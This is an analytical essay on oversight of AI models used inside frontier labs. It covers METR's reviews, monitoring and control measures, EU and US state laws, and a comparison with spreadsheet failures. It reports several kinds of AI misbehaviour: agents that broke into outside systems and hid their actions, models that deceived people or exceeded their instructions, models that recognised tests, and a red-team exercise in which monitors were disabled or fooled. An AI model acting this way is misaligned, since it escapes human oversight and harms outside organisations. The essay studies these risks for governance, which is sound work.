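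Combining evidence like this works if the different kinds would fail for different reasons. Suppose a misaligned model had a 30% chance of getting past each of four checks. If the checks were independent, it would get past all four about 0.8% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If it got past them all for the same reason, the chance could be as high as 30%. For example, the model might be able to tell when someone is testing it, and Anthropic acknowledges that its models may do this more often than the company believes.

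The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment. This may catch gaps in the reasoning, but a model's assessment of its own danger is hardly independent.

### METR's reviews

METR reviewed parts of Anthropic's risk reports three times in 2026. Each time it accepted that catastrophic risk was low or very low, but found problems with how Anthropic had supported or presented its case.

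In May, METR (2026) published the earliest of these reviews, which examined Anthropic's February claim that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to provide much evidence about risk. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because other evidence, including its own tests, indicated that the model couldn't do this kind of research. It would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's report.

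In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) guessed that Anthropic was right that the misalignment risk was low, but mainly because its models had limited capabilities and less because of its safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

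This agreement is less reassuring than it sounds, because limited capability protects people only until a more capable model arrives. METR estimates that Anthropic is now improving its models about twice as fast as before. If the safeguards don't improve as quickly, the same argument could fail for a model that Anthropic starts using a few months later.

Jurkovic and colleagues had read the internal version of the report, and came to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested because of examples left out of the public version. Anthropic may have had good reason to omit them, since a detailed account of what monitors miss could help someone evade them. But the omission gave readers of the public version too favourable an impression of its monitoring.

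### Was the speed-up less than two, or about two?

The public and private versions also differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research (Brinsa, 2026, *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*). In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2." In the private one, it gave a central estimate just below two and thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

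METR used figures in the private version to calculate that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied a 1.97-fold speed-up. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". The public statement was consistent with Anthropic's central estimate but left out the uncertainty. Nobody can measure research speed precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2, as the wide range around METR's later estimate shows.

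A factor of two seems to matter because of Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. In its November review, METR found it plausible that the mid-July models had already crossed this threshold. An early warning is meant to give a company time to prepare, and a company that waits until it is sure loses some of that time. A reader of the public version would have thought the threshold was still some way off.

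### Who watches the agents?

If an Anthropic agent is changing the code that runs the company's computers, it may work in a sandbox, or a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and unacceptable ones) may block a dangerous step. Other software reviews the new code before it is added to the company's systems. Afterwards, an automated monitor checks the record of what the agent did and flags anything suspicious. The monitor can help if the harm is still reversible, as with faulty code that nobody has used yet, but not if the agent has already sent a model's weights elsewhere.

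Before the summer, these checks largely left out evaluations, the tests of what a model can do. In July Anthropic reported that its models had broken into real computer systems during hacking tests, after a mistake in a supplier's setup left them connected to the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had usually reviewed only a sample of evaluation records, after the fact. The company has since extended this kind of monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents. For its own hacking tests, it also added a classifier that blocks escape attempts, ends the task and alerts a person.

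OpenAI has used its GPT-5.4 Thinking model to review tens of millions of agent interactions, according to AINews. In July, OpenAI said it had returned a model to internal use with new safeguards after the model misbehaved. A monitor now reviews long tasks as a whole, because a series of actions can break a rule even if each one looks harmless. It can pause the work and alert the user, who decides whether the model should continue.

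This makes sense when the monitor is wrong, but it also leaves the decision to the person who wants the task finished. Anthropic had a related problem in training, when human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about faulty training tasks as false alarms. Knight Capital's 97 emails also didn't help, because nobody acted on them.

日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can also stop a model's output in a research job within 35 seconds of an order. The company trains models without an internet connection, and its systems stop the work automatically if they detect that a model has got online. The 35-second stop, however, requires somebody to notice the problem and give the order. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over six days without the company's knowledge, so the speed of the stop would have made little difference.

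Managers at Anthropic and OpenAI have stopped work that worried them. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training after a model started leaving notes for a reviewer in its code, including on tasks where nobody had mentioned a reviewer. In April, it froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found faults in over 10% of the tasks. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused training twice in three months. These pauses delayed companies in a close race, so safety concerns evidently have some influence there. But the pauses were voluntary, and the companies could decide not to pause next time.

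OpenAI's new monitoring system has a computing overhead of about 20%, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). The company could use that computing power to train models or serve customers. If it quietly monitored less, outsiders would probably not find out until something went wrong.

### What happened to GPT-6.1 Astra?

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond its instructions without checking back (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*).

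The decision is good evidence that OpenAI's release gate can stop a launch, even shortly before it is due. But a release gate only keeps a model from customers. Jain said OpenAI wanted development to be safe whether "in the company, or when we ship it to users". The company has apparently not said whether its staff stopped using GPT-6.1 Astra.

OpenAI might have withdrawn the model completely or kept it in a sandbox to study why it deceived people. It might also have let the model write code or training data for its successors. That would be the most worrying possibility, because a model that misleads its users and exceeds its instructions could do more damage with access to research systems than with access to one customer's files. The public record doesn't show whether OpenAI did this.

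In an August post, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, OpenAI warned that an upcoming model called Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking ability. That level comes from its Preparedness Framework, which sets out how it manages severe risks and which it was already rewriting. OpenAI also has a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* for models that EU law covers, and the two documents may define catastrophic risk differently.

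On the day it confirmed that it had shelved the model, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argued that developers should have to document a frontier model's safety before continuing a major stage of its training. This requirement would apply much earlier than a check before release, and would cover models that no customer ever uses. But OpenAI described full safety cases as a goal, and was still working on a framework for them.

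### Were the safeguards switched off?

The day after OpenAI's announcement, Alan Chan, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, said at a briefing in Washington that models in internal testing "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". He thought this might have contributed to some recent incidents but didn't say which. His colleague Sam Manning added that the agents in the Hugging Face attack had tried to hide what they had done, which makes monitoring harder. Gioino also quotes Chan as calling the AI tools that investigators used to review the agents' records "super, super unreliable".

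OpenAI had already admitted that its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test that led to the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that this was done to test the models' hacking abilities fully. Anthropic had also admitted that when its models broke into other organisations' systems, they lacked some of the protections of its public versions.

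Testing a model's full abilities is a good reason to remove the safeguards that stop it from hacking, but the company can still monitor the test and keep the model off the internet. The company should probably monitor the test more closely than usual, since it has removed other safeguards.

Chan's criticism is therefore well supported for hacking tests. It is harder to judge for everyday internal work, which Anthropic and OpenAI monitor to some extent. One gap at Anthropic lasted much longer than a test. The Next Web reports that Anthropic left its filters against help with biological weapons off about 133 million contractor chats over eleven months, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August report. The filters had covered customers' chats since Anthropic introduced them in May 2025.

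David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and that it slows down when necessary. Robinson was in a better position to judge than most outsiders, but "broken" doesn't identify a particular check that failed. The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra supports OpenAI's reply, but the company's monitoring failed to flag what its agents were doing to Hugging Face.

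The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). An outsider can't easily tell from an organisation chart whether the people who assess risk still have the time and authority to do it.

### What can outsiders verify?

Outsiders can test a released model or read a published report, but they normally can't see which model a company's staff are using today, what it can access, how much of its work anyone monitors, or how often staff override a warning. Even the date when most employees got access to a model is usually private. METR needed that date to put unreleased models at Anthropic on the same timeline as released ones.

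METR has had the best view so far, but only on terms the companies accepted. For the October review, Jurkovic and colleagues saw only the internal risk report and described their work as "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have blocked publication or removed any part of the review, but did neither. The reviewers expected different terms for future reviews because Anthropic had since announced wider access for independent evaluators.

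METR saw much more for its November work, but it neither asked for nor received access to the unreleased models. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic and its responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the company's redactions made METR's work harder to check, but defended them partly on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive.

METR meets only part of the bank regulation standard for effective challenge. It has the expertise and a good deal of independence, but it can't make a company change or withdraw a model. It also depends on the company for evidence, and will continue to unless the outside auditors that AI companies have promised get stronger rights. For Google DeepMind and Meta, the main independent evidence is still a pilot study that covered one month.

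Even limited outside scrutiny can uncover something the company has missed. Before announcing the break-ins in July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of hacking tests and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that in August, while gathering records for METR, the company found a set that the search had missed. That set contained a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

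Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million records. A first scan picked out 9.2 million for closer review by Claude. A person spending one minute on each would have needed more than 75 years of full-time work. Claude found the same four incidents again and no others as serious. Outsiders would have to repeat the search to confirm this, but only Anthropic has the records.

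## What does the law require of models used only internally?

Anthropic can keep its records private unless a law gives someone else the right to see them, and product safety laws usually start to apply when a company sells or releases something. A toaster must meet electrical safety rules before a shop can sell it, but those rules don't cover a prototype on an engineer's bench. This makes sense for toasters because a faulty prototype can hurt only the people in the room, but an AI agent used inside a company can attack computers outside it, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face.

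Some laws apply before a product reaches the public. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, point out that US nuclear inspectors work inside power plants, with live monitoring data, and that drug companies must send regulators their plans before they begin a clinical trial. The EU, California and New York have each passed a law on frontier models that applies at least partly to internal use. The US federal government has a voluntary agreement with six companies, and Congress is considering several bills.

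### Does the EU's AI Act cover internal use?

The EU's 2024 AI Act does not mention internal deployment by name, so lawyers have to argue from its definitions. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026) concludes that the Act probably covers most internal use but that the question is still open.

The argument over whether the EU AI Act covers internal use depends largely on the difference between a model and a system. A model is the trained network itself, while a system, such as a coding agent, is a model plus the software, tools and permissions that let it do a job. The Act applies to a company that places either one on the EU market. It also applies to a company that puts a system "into service", which the Act defines to include supplying it "for own use in the Union".

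An internal coding agent therefore seems to fall under the Act once staff in the EU start using it. It is less clear whether the Act covers the model inside the agent, because for models it mentions only "placing on the market", which does not naturally describe letting one's own staff use something. The model's status matters more than the agent's because the duties on severe risks apply to general-purpose models.

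Pistillo relies mainly on Recital 97, one of the explanatory notes at the start of the Act. Under this recital, if a company builds its own model into its own system and puts that system into service, the model "should be considered to be placed on the market". On this reading, the Act covers nearly every internally deployed model, because a model needs tools and permissions to do much useful work. Pistillo also considers a broader argument, that any use in the company's own business counts as "placing on the market". European Commission guidelines support this argument by listing a model "used for internal processes" as an example, but he finds it less persuasive because it would leave little difference between placing something on the market and putting it into service.

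Recital 97 also contains the best argument against coverage. It exempts a company that uses its own model only for in-house work that is "not essential for providing a product or a service" to outsiders and doesn't affect people's rights. A model that drafts internal memos would probably qualify. One that writes the training code for next year's public chatbot probably would not, although the company could argue that the model wasn't essential because its engineers could have written the code themselves. A company that kept a whole series of models in-house would have a stronger case for exemption. Courts use recitals to interpret a law but can't let them override its articles, so neither half of Recital 97 settles whether internal models are covered.

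The Act also exempts systems and models that a company develops and uses for the "sole purpose of scientific research and development". An AI company might argue that this covers automated AI research. Pistillo thinks the exemption is much narrower, because "sole" rules out a model with any second use and because another recital treats research aimed at products separately. He distinguishes the two kinds of research using a test from EU chemicals law, which counts work as scientific research if it happens under controlled conditions and involves less than a tonne of a substance a year.

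By analogy, a small model that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study it would be exempt, but an agent that looks for ways to train the next product on fewer chips would not. Pistillo accepts that the analogy is only a rough guide. The Large Hadron Collider is clearly scientific despite its size, and a scientific discovery about how models learn may end up in the next product.

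Another exemption covers research, testing and development before a model or system goes on the market or into service. The exemption is easy to apply if training ends before use begins, but the two can overlap. According to a company document that Pistillo quotes, Anthropic's staff used several early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 while the company was still training it, so it isn't clear when the exemption would have ended.

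Even on the broadest reading, the Act requires some connection with the EU. A US company would have one if staff in a European office used the system, or used research results the system had produced elsewhere. If only staff in California used a model and nothing it produced reached Europe, the Act might not apply.

Pistillo's reading is more convincing for models that help build products. If the Act excluded those models, it would still cover a simple, specialised system that a company built for its own staff, but not the company's most capable models. Lawmakers probably didn't want that, though the Act doesn't explicitly settle the question.

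### What EU regulators would see

The AI Act states its duties in general terms, and a Code of Practice from July 2025 fills in the details for companies that choose to sign it. The Code's safety chapter covers models that pose "systemic risk", meaning the risk of harm large enough to affect society as a whole, and lists the ability to automate AI research as one source of this risk. Signatories must assess these risks throughout a model's life, including before release, and may continue developing or using the model only if they judge the risks acceptable.

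Companies must also send regulators two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework describes in general how the company manages risk. The Model Report gives detailed results for a particular model. The company must explain in this report how it has used the model to develop, oversee or evaluate other models, and how it plans to use AI to improve the model over the next six months. It must update the report when the model's abilities change materially, for example because the model has access to more tools. Companies must also report serious incidents, such as a major cybersecurity breach, even if they never release the model involved.

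Kwon and Casper note that the Model Report is due only when a company places the model on the market. For a purely internal model, regulators would get the general framework and any incident reports but no test results. But if Recital 97 makes internal use count as placing on the market, the company arguably owes a Model Report as well, so the dispute over that phrase may decide whether European regulators learn what an unreleased model can do.

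The Act has the largest penalties of the three laws. As passed in 2024, it allows the European Commission, from August 2026, to fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million.

### California's SB 53

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, covers internal use explicitly, so it doesn't rely on an equivalent of Recital 97. It applies to any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Because the threshold is based on computation, a company can't avoid the law by never selling the model. The law doesn't cover smaller models, including a specialised one that a company might build to monitor its larger ones. The main duties apply to developers with revenue above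 $500 million in the previous year.

These developers must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The framework must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. It must also describe how the company reviews its risk assessments before it releases a model or decides to "use it extensively internally".

SB 53 requires each large developer to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use. These summaries are due every three months, though the company can choose another "reasonable" schedule if it informs the office in writing. They are confidential. The law also requires a public report on each new model, but only when the company makes the model available to a third party. Anthropic would not have to publish such a report on Model 2,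 its unreleased model, unless it gave a third party access.

SB 53 covers only very large harms. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price doesn't count as damage. The incident must also involve a model helping someone make a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

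Developers must report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it, and state whether the incident involved internal use. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, developers must tell the police or another suitable authority within 24 hours.

It is debatable whether the attack on Hugging Face was such an incident. Three of the four definitions require death, injury or catastrophic harm, and there is no sign that the attack caused any. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if the deception demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk" and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI's agents used an unapproved message board and reportedly tried to hide what they had done. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills rather than their honesty, so the exception for tests might not apply.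 But a prosecutor would have to show that the behaviour made a catastrophe materially more likely. The public may never find out whether OpenAI reported the attack to California, because such reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

SB 53 also protects some whistleblowers. This matters because outsiders rarely see internal failures, and managers can tell staff to keep quiet about them, as they did at AXA Rosenberg. The law forbids AI developers from silencing or punishing "covered employees" who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law. Employees can report to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell the employee who made the report, every month, what they have done about it.

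However, "covered employee" means someone whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who happens to notice an agent copying files it shouldn't may not qualify. California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees who report a breach of SB 53, but it may not protect those who report a dangerous practice that is legal.

A large developer that breaks SB 53 risks a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can sue for it. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to all of the law's duties. The penalty also applies if a company fails to follow its own framework. This gives legal force to promises that used to be voluntary, but it may encourage companies to promise less.

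### New York's RAISE Act

New York's governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, after agreeing with lawmakers to amend it. She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The amendment replaced most of the original text with California's. *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a comparison by the law firm Cooley, notes that the amendment added the quarterly summaries of risk from internal use and describes them as matching California's. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* still differs from SB 53 in several ways that affect internal models.

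| | California | New York |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Schedule for internal-use summaries | Every three months, or another schedule the company sets | Every three months, or another schedule the state accepts |
| Sharing summaries with other agencies | Not among the documents officials may pass on | Allowed |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the company has good reason to believe it happened |
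| Registration of developers | None | Required, with renewal at least every two years |
| Whistleblower protection | For some safety staff | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for later ones |

Most of these differences make New York's version stricter. For example, if a company's reporting schedule seems too slow, New York officials can reject it, while California officials can only argue that it is unreasonable.

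An office in New York's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks, will run the scheme. From January, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's name, addresses, owners and contacts, but not its models, whereas the 2011 guidance asked banks to list their models. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

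The act applies only to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in New York. A company could therefore avoid the act for an internal model by keeping both the work and the users outside the state. However, the new office can make its own rules and may consider further reporting requirements, so it could ask for more than summaries without waiting for the legislature.

### Three gaps, and whether they have narrowed

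Kwon and Casper studied these laws and one federal bill as they stood in January 2026. They found gaps in what the laws cover, in when companies must assess their models, and in what regulators can learn.

California's SB 53 doesn't define "extensively", so it is unclear which internal uses it covers. If 30 researchers use a new model for six weeks to write training code, the company could call this extensive use, which its framework must address before the use begins, or an experiment, which it can address later. The law has no test based on the number of users, the length of use or how much the company relies on the results. New York's lawmakers kept the same undefined word in the version that the governor signed in March. In Europe, Pistillo's analysis has clarified the arguments, but companies still don't have an answer.

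The difficulty is partly real, because the same agent can do useful work for a company and be the subject of an experiment on the same afternoon. A definition that covered every such case would also burden harmless research.

The timing gap exists because laws mostly require assessments on fixed dates or before a release, while an internal model can change every day. Kwon and Casper imagine a company that assesses a model in January, then trains it further and connects it to new tools throughout February. By March the model may be much more capable, but if the company judged each change too small to matter, it has nothing new to disclose.

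A company can also start using a model internally and release it before the next summary is due. In early 2026, METR estimated that the companies' best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average, a figure Pistillo cites. If a company used each model internally for two months before releasing it, and sent the state a summary every three months, about one model in three would reach the public before a summary was due. A longer delay would make this less likely. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months, long enough for two summaries to have fallen due.

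The EU's code handles changes to a model better than the US laws do, because giving a model more tools can require a new report. But the company decides whether the change is material. As of 2026, none of the three laws has closed this gap, and faster progress makes it more serious. If models improve twice as fast, twice as much change goes unreported between quarterly summaries.

Kwon and Casper's clearest example of regulators' lack of information is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. It would let the Department of Energy demand a developer's code, training data and model weights. But officials could not ask for a model they didn't know about, and they would have little reason to suspect that a model existed if no customer used it. The bill would also ban deploying a model without complying,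 but the ban would not cover internal use because the bill defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the company.

This gap has narrowed the most, though not by much. California can now receive regular summaries, and New York will soon know which companies to ask. Kwon and Casper had already accounted for both laws' provisions, so the change since January is that New York's have become law. Neither state receives the test data behind the summaries or has an independent way to check them. An official with only a summary would be in a weaker position than METR's reviewers, who read Anthropic's full internal risk report.

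### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and Elon Musk's xAI, which later reports list under SpaceX. The companies promised internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

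The accord had no firm timetable until 3 December, when the companies and the government's AI task force agreed on deadlines for four of its main goals. Reuters reported that the companies are to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Standards for internal controls and reviews by company boards are due in January (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*), so the auditors may start work before anyone has agreed on the standards they are supposed to check.

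The accord is nonbinding (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026, quoting the news site Semafor), so a company that missed a deadline would break a promise but not the law. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." That is a little harsh, since outside auditors go beyond self-policing, although the companies will hire them.

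For unreleased models, the accord has one advantage over most product law because it covers a company's internal controls, which operate whether or not the company releases anything. An auditor who checks those controls could also check how staff use a model that no customer has seen. The usefulness of these checks will depend on whether auditors can see the records of internal agents, publish what they find and make a company act on it. Without the power to make a company act, they would fall short of what bank regulators call effective challenge. The White House is considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

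### What would Congress's proposals change?

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026) describes three larger proposals in Congress, none of which has become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of frontier models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws, so California's and New York's rules on internal use would survive.

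The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards, so a company would not have to meet any before its staff used an unreleased model. The Act's regulator might still learn about the model through evaluations.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. This is a strong requirement, but as with other rules triggered by release, a company would not need approval for a model it never releases. Unless the regulator also used its blocking power against internal use, the bill could encourage companies to keep their best models in-house for longer.

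The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican supporter, would do the most about internal use. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies, much as nuclear inspectors work inside power plants, so officials would not have to wait for a release or rely on a summary. It would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. This might benefit a company like Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI covering the test and no say in how OpenAI ran it. The government could also require limits on how fast a model's capabilities grow, which would directly affect AI research automation.

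Most of the draft's measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, evaluators might not arrive until the middle of 2028. At the recent pace, companies would have built and used several more generations of models by then.

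## Where does the comparison with spreadsheets hold, and where does it fail?

An analyst's workbook and a frontier model have little in common as software. The comparison is really between the organisations that use them, and the argument goes like this:

1. Organisations check internal-use tools less than products because these tools have no release gate, their builders check their own work, nobody has a complete list of them, few outsiders can see them fail, and they have wide access to data and systems.
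2. Light checking has let errors in internal tools survive and grow into large losses.
3. The same five conditions hold for AI models in internal use.
4. Therefore, AI companies' internal use of their models is under-governed.

These premises alone don't show that internal AI use is under-governed. Light checking is often sensible, and internal use is under-governed only if it gets fewer checks than its risks justify. The argument also needs the premise that internal AI use could do enough harm to justify the burden of stricter checks, and the history of spreadsheets can't establish this.

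The five conditions explain light checking fairly well, but they don't make it inevitable. Bank regulators changed several of them by asking for inventories and independent validation.

The argument about losses depends only on cases where a missing check let an expensive error persist, such as those at Knight Capital and AXA Rosenberg. It doesn't depend on internal tools costing more than products do, which lists of disasters can't show. JPMorgan is a weaker example because its reviewers examined the faulty model and approved it. Its case is more relevant to an AI company whose reviewers have too little power than to one with no reviewers.

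### Do the five conditions hold inside AI companies?

| Condition | The analyst's workbook | An AI model in internal use | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No release gate | Use began when she saved the file | Some companies review the model first, but outsiders seldom have a say | Partly |
| Builder checks own work | She was the only checker | Other staff and invited outsiders also check, but the company decides | Partly |
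| No complete list | Managers didn't know the file mattered | The company knows its main models, but perhaps not every version and use | Mostly not |
| Few outsiders see failures | Only colleagues saw the results | Outsiders depend mainly on what the company publishes | Mostly |
| Wide access | The file loaded prices from a database | Agents may change code and start training runs | Yes |

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe some checks for the internal stage, but it is hard to decide when a model has to pass them. Kwon and Casper describe how a model can move gradually from experiments to routine work without a clear moment of deployment, much as the workbook became essential. Staff can also adapt one approved model into several variants that then change separately. Customers discourage this in a released product because they need a stable version.

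Internal use also starts well before the checks for public release. In *If it's not safe for the public*, Brinton used a METR chart to compare Anthropic's best internal and public models from late February to late September 2026. The internal model led by an average of about five points on a capability index.

The analyst worked alone, while an AI company has teams who can test a colleague's model. But the company is still checking its own work, because its managers decide whether the results are good enough. Six METR employees now work in Anthropic's offices and can use its internal tools, although Anthropic can make METR remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

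Any of the four companies in METR's pilot study could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information. METR acknowledges that its need for good relations with the companies affected some of its decisions, such as how hard to resist redactions. Bank examiners don't have this problem because they can examine a bank without its permission.

The inventory problem is much smaller for AI companies, which probably have only a few frontier models in wide use at once rather than hundreds of thousands of spreadsheets. But a list of models doesn't show what their copies are doing. An inventory of OpenAI's models, for example, would not have revealed the agents' unapproved message board. Kwon and Casper add that systems are hard to tell apart when models call other models and change the code those models depend on.

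Outsiders learn little about internal use unless the company tells them or the harm reaches another organisation, as it did at Hugging Face. Anthropic acknowledges in the summary of its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs".

Wide access is the condition that most clearly holds, because internal agents may work directly on the code and computers behind new models. Kwon and Casper point out that employees with the right permissions can also change a model's standing instructions, and so could make it do something harmful, on purpose or through bad wording. Sandboxes and classifiers limit what agents can reach. The analyst's macro had no such limits, but it only ever did one thing.

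### Differences that weaken the comparison

Nobody studied the workbook for dangers, but AI companies employ specialists to look for them in their models and publish some of what they find. Anthropic's *Measurements* covers how much of the company's research AI performs, how well the company oversees its agents, and how it divides its computing power. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December, gives Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, was responding to OpenAI's release of its own record, and wrote that developers must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight". These publications make it hard to argue that Anthropic has simply overlooked the risk.

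The people using the models are also experts, and some of their checks work. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says monitoring at the four companies in the pilot caught many instances of harmful behaviour, although its quality varied. METR also concluded that the companies' agents could not have hidden a large unauthorised operation from an active investigation.

But expertise helps less when nobody knows how to test for the fault. Someone reviewing JPMorgan's spreadsheet could have recalculated the average and found the error in the formula. Reviewers can't check a model's aims this way. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has made a model safer or only taught it to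 do well on the tests.

The most important difference is why outsiders see so little. The analyst's managers ignored her workbook because it seemed unimportant. Anthropic knew how important METR's evidence was, and removed most of the best evidence to avoid helping other developers. Stix and colleagues describe a "winner takes all" contest, in which the company furthest ahead in automating research can use its lead to get further ahead. That company could lose a great deal by explaining how its models speed up its work.

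Secrecy and neglect need different remedies. An organisation can deal with neglect by listing its tools and giving somebody the time and authority to check them. When a company keeps secrets for commercial reasons, outsiders need a right to see its records, and the company needs some assurance that they won't pass on what they learn. More warnings about the risks of internal use would achieve little, since the companies publish them themselves.

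AI companies have also shown some neglect. Anthropic left its biological-weapons filters off contractors' chats for eleven months. Sabin (2026) reports in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that OpenAI failed to act on early warnings before its internal tests harmed an outside company in July.

### Differences that strengthen the comparison

Unlike a wrong formula, which stays in the spreadsheet until somebody finds it, an agent can work around a check. METR found that agents given hard tasks routinely deceived people or exceeded the limits set for them in order to complete the tasks or appear to have done so. Outside artificial scenarios, it knew of no agent that had taken extreme action to gain long-term power.

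A METR researcher also spent several weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model, and disabled or fooled the company's monitors with modest effort. This overstates what a real model could do, because the monitors had no access to the researcher's notes and brainstorming, which would have exposed the researcher almost immediately. Today's models have to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and a monitor can read it, so METR thinks these monitors would be very hard for them to beat. A future model that could plan without writing out its reasoning would be much more dangerous.

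This matters for *d*, the chance that a review catches a serious error. In Panko's experiments, people missed 40% of the errors on average, even though the errors didn't change when somebody looked for them. If a model behaves better whenever it recognises a test, *d* will be lowest for the models that reviewers most need to catch, and a detection rate measured on ordinary mistakes would overstate it.

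A flaw in a model can also affect every copy at once. If 1,000 employees each have an independent 1% chance of mishandling a rare situation, about ten will get it wrong, and it is extremely unlikely that even 30 will. Now suppose 1,000 agents run on the same model, and there is a 1% chance that the model has a flaw that makes every copy fail. The average is still ten failures, but there is a 99% chance that none fail and a 1% chance that all 1,000 do.

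Real agents fall between these extremes, because they get different instructions and the same model can give different answers. Copied spreadsheets have the same weakness, but each copy usually runs only when a person opens it.

The workbook could pass its errors into next quarter's copy, but unlike a model used for AI research, it did not help design a more powerful replacement. Kwon and Casper describe internal use as "upstream" of public use because a company's choices about its internal models affect what it can release later and how soon. Even if every released model so far has been safe, the public has an interest in how the company builds the next one. A mistake could outlast the model that made it, although retraining might remove it.

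Spreadsheets have already done irreversible harm to outsiders, including the Afghan applicants, so AI differs here only in degree. The difference could be very large, though, because someone who stole a model could run many copies of it.

### Pathogens, chemicals, nuclear plants and aircraft

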